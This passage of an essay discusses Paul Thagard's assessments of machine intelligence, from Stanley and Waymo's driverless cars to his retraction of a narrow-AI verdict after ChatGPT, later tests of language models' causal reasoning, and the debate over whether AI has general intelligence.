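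The self-driving car scores little or nothing on most other items. A car that drives very well in Phoenix can't use that skill to stack a dishwasher. It doesn't need analogy or much language, and it creates nothing new that people would value. On emotion, the penalty it assigns to hitting a cyclist earns it no more credit than AlphaZero got for its value estimate.

Whether self-driving cars could be conscious is disputed. *AI and Consciousness* notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make them so. Dehaene is a leading advocate of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A car could similarly share a fuel warning among its navigation, planning and speech systems. Even on that theory, the cars of 2021 did not yet merit a mark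 for consciousness. Thagard also looks for brain mechanisms, which makes the case weaker still.

### Stanley and the Chinese room

Thagard had written about driverless cars long before *Bots and Beasts*. In October 2005, a Volkswagen Touareg called Stanley won the Grand Challenge, a race organised by the American military research agency DARPA. It drove 132 miles through the Mojave Desert in just under seven hours with nobody on board. No vehicle had travelled eight miles in the first race the year before.

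Thrun, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2006), who helped to build Stanley, say that its software relied mainly on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. Laser scanners on the roof measured the ground ahead, and the software divided that ground into small squares and marked each one as drivable, blocked or unknown. The lasers had a useful range of only about 25 metres, too short for high speed. The software therefore learned the colour of the safe ground from camera images and looked for ground of the same colour farther away.

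In *Robosemantics*, Parisien and Thagard (2008) used the car to ask how a machine's internal states can have meaning. A rock reflects the laser, which causes a square to be marked "blocked", and the mark causes the car to steer round the rock. The mark can also be wrong. During testing, small errors in the car's estimate of its tilt produced obstacles that weren't there, and the team had to write software to allow for these errors. There is a good case that, even if nobody is looking at the screen, a state represents the terrain when it depends on the terrain, guides action on it and can be wrong about it.

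Parisien and Thagard concluded that Stanley refutes arguments from meaning that a machine can't be genuinely intelligent. The best known of these is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle set out in *Minds Brains Programs*. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to those that come in. People outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't. He argues that a computer can't understand merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shapes.

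Stanley's symbols were connected to the world, unlike those in Searle's rulebook. Philosophers had already imagined such a case in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the robot reply, which holds that if a computer has cameras and wheels, its symbols can acquire meaning as a child's words do. Searle answered that sensors only supply more symbols. If a tape in the room printed the digits from a video camera, he would have more to process but still wouldn't know what any of it meant.

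The answer works less well for Stanley than for the room. A man running Stanley's program by hand would not know he was driving, but he is only one part of the system, and what he knows doesn't determine what the system's states represent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point about robots in 1980. He argued that even if a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, it doesn't follow that every link is wrong.

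Thagard has also said that robotic cars refute the Chinese room argument, but this claim is too strong. Stanley shows that a computer's states can be about rocks and roads, but it had no language, and Searle's argument was about understanding language. Searle also came to tie understanding to consciousness, which a desert race cannot test. On the checklist, Stanley justifies some credit for images, concepts and a modest understanding of terrain.

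### Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars have since become an ordinary service in some cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Amazon's Zoox, Tesla and several Chinese companies also run robotaxis, some on a much smaller scale.

Waymo's safety record is good. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). Waymo's cars had driven those miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025. The researchers took the human drivers' crashes from police reports in the same areas and adjusted for where the Waymo cars drove. The cars had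 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. The second figure is less certain because serious crashes are rare, but Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles to September 2025.

The comparison is limited because Waymo's staff did the analysis, the human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and remote workers advise the cars when they get stuck. It also provides little evidence about deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average human driving would be expected to cause less than one in 56.7 million miles. Still, these limits probably don't fully explain such large reductions.

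Whether a good safety record counts against a low mark for understanding depends on how the cars avoid crashes. A car that looks in every direction, reacts quickly and never drinks could be much safer than a person without understanding much about the street. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The car reacted very well, but parents were dropping off their children at that time of day, and a careful driver who knew what that meant might have been going more slowly. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the car had been cautious enough.

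Unusual situations are a better test of understanding, because Thagard's account of it includes applying knowledge in new situations. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. That December, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. They could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. People also pass school buses and mishandle dark junctions, so these failures don't justify a zero. The crash figures justify a much higher mark for problem solving than a self-driving car could have earned in 2021, but the mark for understanding traffic should rise less.

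## Why Thagard judged the machines narrow, and what he later withdrew

Watson could not drive, AlphaZero could not set an alarm, and a self-driving car could not play a single move of Go. In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard drew on such limits for a general argument about machines and people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each leading machine does well on only a few of the twenty items on the checklist.
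2. People have all twenty and use them together.
3. People also learn how to learn, which the machines can't do.
4. The machines have no consciousness or emotion, and much less creativity than people.
5. The machines are therefore narrow, and their intelligence falls far short of human intelligence.
6. Filling the gaps will probably take centuries rather than decades.

The first five steps describe machines that existed in 2021. The last is a forecast, and Thagard (2025) cites page 90 of the book as its source in *Notes for Chapter 1*. The description of the 2021 machines could be right even if the forecast is wrong.

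People combine the items to solve everyday problems. A plumber looking at a damp ceiling, for example, pictures the pipes above it, remembers a similar leak in another house and asks the owner when the stain appeared. Worry about the wiring makes her turn off the power before she touches anything. Within a minute or two, she has used an image, an analogy, language and an emotion on one problem. Watson had some capacity for language, and AlphaZero had something like concepts for chess, but they were separate programs, and neither could use the other's abilities.

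AlphaZero lacked the ability to learn how to learn, which Thagard presents as just one human advantage, when it had to start shogi from scratch. A chess player who takes up shogi already knows to study openings, replay lost games and look for moves that threaten two pieces at once.

"Narrow" also has a fairly settled meaning in AI research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 described narrow AI as systems that perform "particular functions" that used to need human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that bats, calculators and chess programs outdo people in narrow domains. By these definitions, a machine can be both superhuman and narrow, as AlphaZero was. Thagard was right to judge the machines he rated narrow.

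The forecast of centuries of work doesn't follow from that verdict. A report card shows which abilities a machine lacks, but not how long engineers would need to add them. The forecast also requires an assumption about pace, for instance that researchers must build each missing ability separately, as IBM's engineers built Watson's scorers. Past experience gave this assumption some support, since in Thagard's timeline symbolic AI took 61 years to get from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thinking to a quiz champion. But OpenAI built its first GPT, an early language model, in 2018, three years before *Bots and Beasts* came out.

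### What Thagard took back

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after *Bots and Beasts* appeared. In the January 2026 draft of *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard writes that the release made his evaluation obsolete. After restating his forecast of centuries, he adds, "I have never been so wrong so fast." MIT Press lists the new book for February 2027 as *Boom or Doom?*.

Thagard lists feats of the new models that no single person could match. They can pass the American medical and bar exams, write working code in dozens of programming languages, translate between English and a hundred other languages, and compose a poem in any standard form. He thinks ChatGPT already writes better poems and stories than most people and reasons better about science than anyone without an advanced degree. Its original version was the first program he had seen convincingly pass the Turing test,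 in which people try to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

"Obsolete" is the right word for the ratings because they no longer describe the best AI. The low mark AlphaZero got in 2021 still fits it, since it can still only play board games. Thagard may have conceded more than he had to about the forecast. The gaps he listed included emotion and consciousness, which he believes current models still lack. He also expects machines with consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning, which might claim the same rights as people, only in "the remote future". So the forecast, though badly wrong about most of the gaps, might still turn out right if it meant that closing every one of them would take centuries.

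### Why one program could cover so many items

A language model starts by turning each word, or part of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. It also encodes the word's position, because "the cat chases the chipmunk" and "the chipmunk chases the cat" contain the same words. A process called attention then scores how much each word should affect the interpretation of another. In "the cat chased the chipmunk because it was hungry", for example, a high score can connect "it" with "cat". The model can make such connections across many pages.

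The network uses the result to predict what comes next. During training, backpropagation calculates how each of the network's billions of connections contributed to a wrong prediction and adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further with human feedback, and many newer models also work through hard problems step by step before answering.

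Most of this training isn't aimed at any particular task, but a system can predict the next line of a proof, recipe or legal argument more easily if it can follow what came before. Thagard quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that training a system to predict the next word really well forces it to understand what people are saying. Whether or not "understand" is the right word, the resulting models can handle almost any subject. Thagard calls them "topically universal", unlike earlier AI, and this breadth removes the main reason for calling them narrow.

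Language models also have part of what Thagard means by learning to learn. Suppose a user invents a language in which the plural of "mip" is "mipoko" and the plural of "dran" is "dranoko", then asks for the plural of "sut". A model will usually answer "sutoko", though nobody trained it on this language. Training has given it a general ability to pick up new patterns from a few examples. But its connections don't change during the conversation, and Thagard notes that ChatGPT learns nothing from the millions of people who use it. Saved notes can carry facts from one conversation to the next, but the model becomes a better learner only when its developers train it again.

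### Thagard's tests of explanation and cause

Thagard attributes mental states by inference to the best explanation, so it was natural for him to test whether a machine could make such inferences. In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (2024), he proposed benchmarks for both inventing and judging hypotheses. He concluded that ChatGPT could do both in many domains, although it was limited to words and pictures. In his 2026 draft, he adds that ChatGPT picked the best of several competing theories in more than twenty domains. For example, it judged that human energy use explains global warming better than random fluctuation does.

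The climate example is weak evidence of inference, because many web pages contain the same conclusion. Thagard's procedure requires an examiner to consider alternative explanations, and the obvious one here is that ChatGPT repeated its training text. A good test needs a question whose answer is hard to find in that text.

Two of his other tests came from critics of the technology. In 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, because explaining involves saying what would have happened otherwise. Their example was an apple that falls when someone opens their hand. Thagard asked ChatGPT what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, and what would happen without gravity. It answered both questions correctly, about as well as his son, an engineer. This shows that the program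 can give such answers, but it is weaker evidence of how the program arrived at them, because falling apples are a common example in physics textbooks.

The other test came from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. In her experiments, small children see that some objects set off a machine and have to work out which objects are "blickets". Gopnik and colleagues reported that LaMDA, an early Google language model, failed this kind of task. Thagard gave ChatGPT a version with "gooble" in place of "blicket", so that it couldn't just look up the answer. It immediately worked out that setting off the machine mattered, not shape or colour, and identified the right object. Changing the name was a sensible precaution, but the puzzle still resembled a famous experiment.

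Thagard also reports ChatGPT's account of how it solved the puzzle, including its statement that it hadn't used Bayesian probabilities. That account deserves little weight, because a language model can write a convincing account of its reasoning that doesn't match what happened in its network. Thagard mentions misleading explanations as a weakness of models that reason step by step.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between people and four language models. Their problems had two possible causes of one effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet and you find out that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. People and models both rated how likely one event was, given information about the others. GPT-3.5's answers often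 made no sense, but the better models came close to human judgments and sometimes followed probability theory more closely than people did. This difference between models supports Thagard's suspicion that some critics had tested already outdated models. Newer tests of explanatory inference include *AbductionBench* (2026).

### What he grants and what he still doubts

Thagard now accepts that language models know things, within limits, and his overall verdict is that ChatGPT is "at least somewhat capable of knowledge". He analyses knowledge as he analysed intelligence, so a model can lack some typical features and still qualify. In his view, ChatGPT has internal states that represent the world, and its knowledge explains why it answers so many questions well. It falls short in practical skill, because it can tell you how to milk a cow but can't milk one. He also considers reliability, citing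 estimates of ChatGPT's error rate that range from about 3% to 20%, and says he could accept the lower figure but not the higher one.

Thagard is less sure how a model's answers can be justified. A person who says there is no largest whole number can give the proof that persuaded them, which is that adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. ChatGPT can state this proof too, but Thagard points out that we can't know whether the proof is why it gives the answer. The answer comes from the combined effect of all its training. The same problem affects its choices between scientific theories, though people can at least check the reasons it offers.

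Thagard suspects that training produces something like the explanatory coherence that his own theory describes. If one document gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, the many that give Ottawa will outweigh it. But he presents this as a project for future research. Agreement among documents is also a poor guide to the truth when most of them repeat the same mistake.

Thagard compares ChatGPT's verbal grasp of causation with that of epidemiologists, who specialise in finding the causes of disease. But a person who shoves a stuck door also feels effort and fatigue, and Thagard thinks the model can't experience these conscious, emotional aspects of causation. He expects that connecting models to robots would let them learn the physical side of pushing and pulling, but not the feeling. Models also lack the brain's way of keeping track of time, though he thinks clocks and words for time are enough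 for good causal reasoning.

Thagard doesn't think that a lack of consciousness rules out knowledge, because people use a lot of knowledge unconsciously, as when they skate or form a grammatical sentence. His view on emotion hasn't changed. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* sides with him against proposals for empathic AI, but argues that the biochemistry of emotions isn't the whole issue and that simulating them is "strategic and unreasonable". This further argument is useful because a critic can ask why hormones should matter if a machine behaves in the same way. In Thagard's theory, signals from the body are part of what an emotion is, so kind words from a program without a body can't be enough, but anyone who rejects the theory will need another reason.

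Thagard's expectations about timing have changed completely. Gary Marcus argues that current AI is fundamentally unable to capture a toddler's common sense, for instance about what containers do. Thagard replies that he won't be surprised if AI models equal people in common-sense reasoning within a few years and surpass almost everyone in scientific reasoning.

### Objections to the checklist

A checklist drawn from human intelligence gives no credit for abilities that people lack, such as a bat's sonar or a program's ability to read a thousand reports in an afternoon. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) partly answers this objection by arguing that calling quantum mechanics an impressive achievement isn't biased towards humans. The theory transformed our understanding of nature and led to semiconductors, and its value doesn't depend on who discovered it. This is a good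 defence of features such as problem solving and creating, whose results can be valuable whoever or whatever produces them, but a much weaker defence of requiring human mental images or human emotions.

The same paper suggests that human achievement may need no special ingredient, since people build on one another's work over generations. In that case, comparing one machine with one outstanding person is slightly misleading, because a physicist relies on centuries of other people's mathematics much as a language model relies on other people's writing.

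A more serious objection to requiring human mechanisms is that a machine may succeed by other means. But knowing the mechanism helps an examiner predict how far a success will carry over to new situations. Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's results that it would misjudge a ring of stones, and only a closer look at how it evaluated groups could have revealed the weakness. In 2021, a machine's lack of analogy or broad concepts was a good reason to expect it to fail outside its own task.

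Language models weaken that defence, and Thagard has partly withdrawn it. He acknowledges that their mechanisms differ greatly from those of human thought, yet he credits them with knowledge and understanding. He still considers mechanisms, though. His new chapter on machine intelligence discusses them in a separate section from features, and his last chapter argues that generative AI is a poor model of human minds and brains. These positions are compatible if a machine can earn a mark for analogy by performing the same function, even through very different mechanisms.

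A list of items also doesn't show which gaps will be hard to close. A review in *Essays in Philosophy*, quoted by Penguin Random House, praises Thagard for illuminating many features of intelligence, which a list can do without ranking them by difficulty. But in the preface to *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard claimed that his assessment of AI's limitations gave "a clear blueprint for future research". A blueprint of missing parts suggests that engineers should add them one at a time. AI companies instead trained ever larger networks on ever more text, and their systems improved on many items at once.

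A likely reason is that the text already contained the results of several human mechanisms. People use concepts, rules and analogies when they write, so a network that picks these up can predict their writing better. Writing conveys far less of how a racing pulse or a heavy box feels. This would help to explain why language models advanced so quickly on concepts and analogies while Thagard's marks for emotion and consciousness hardly moved, though it is much easier to see now than in 2021.

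### Problem solving, creating and general intelligence

Two results from early 2026 show how far AI had advanced on the features where the machines Thagard rated had been very limited. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a proof for a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated it into Lean for checking. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that sixteen copies of the company's model Claude, working in parallel, had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines. A compiler turns code that people write into instructions a processor can run, and this one could build the Linux kernel.

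The compiler counts mainly towards problem solving. Programmers already had good compilers, so a new one had limited value. But the agents had to divide the work, find their own mistakes and keep thousands of parts consistent, and none of the machines Thagard rated could have done anything similar. The proof also counts towards creating, because it was new and valuable to mathematicians and would have surprised anyone who believed Thagard's 2021 forecast. AI systems have since done far more in mathematics, so a low mark for creating is no longer defensible in that field.

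Carlini set the agents' goal and designed the tests that kept them working toward it, which leaves open whether such systems act for themselves. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes an objection that general intelligence requires agency and autonomy. If it does, language models don't have general intelligence, and perhaps never could. Chen and his colleagues accept that today's models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start a task. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when someone asks.

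Thagard's way of defining concepts supports the reply, because intentional action is only one of twenty items. Someone who thinks autonomy is essential would have to show that its absence limits the other items too. They could argue, for example, that a system that never chooses its own questions can't decide which problems are worth solving.
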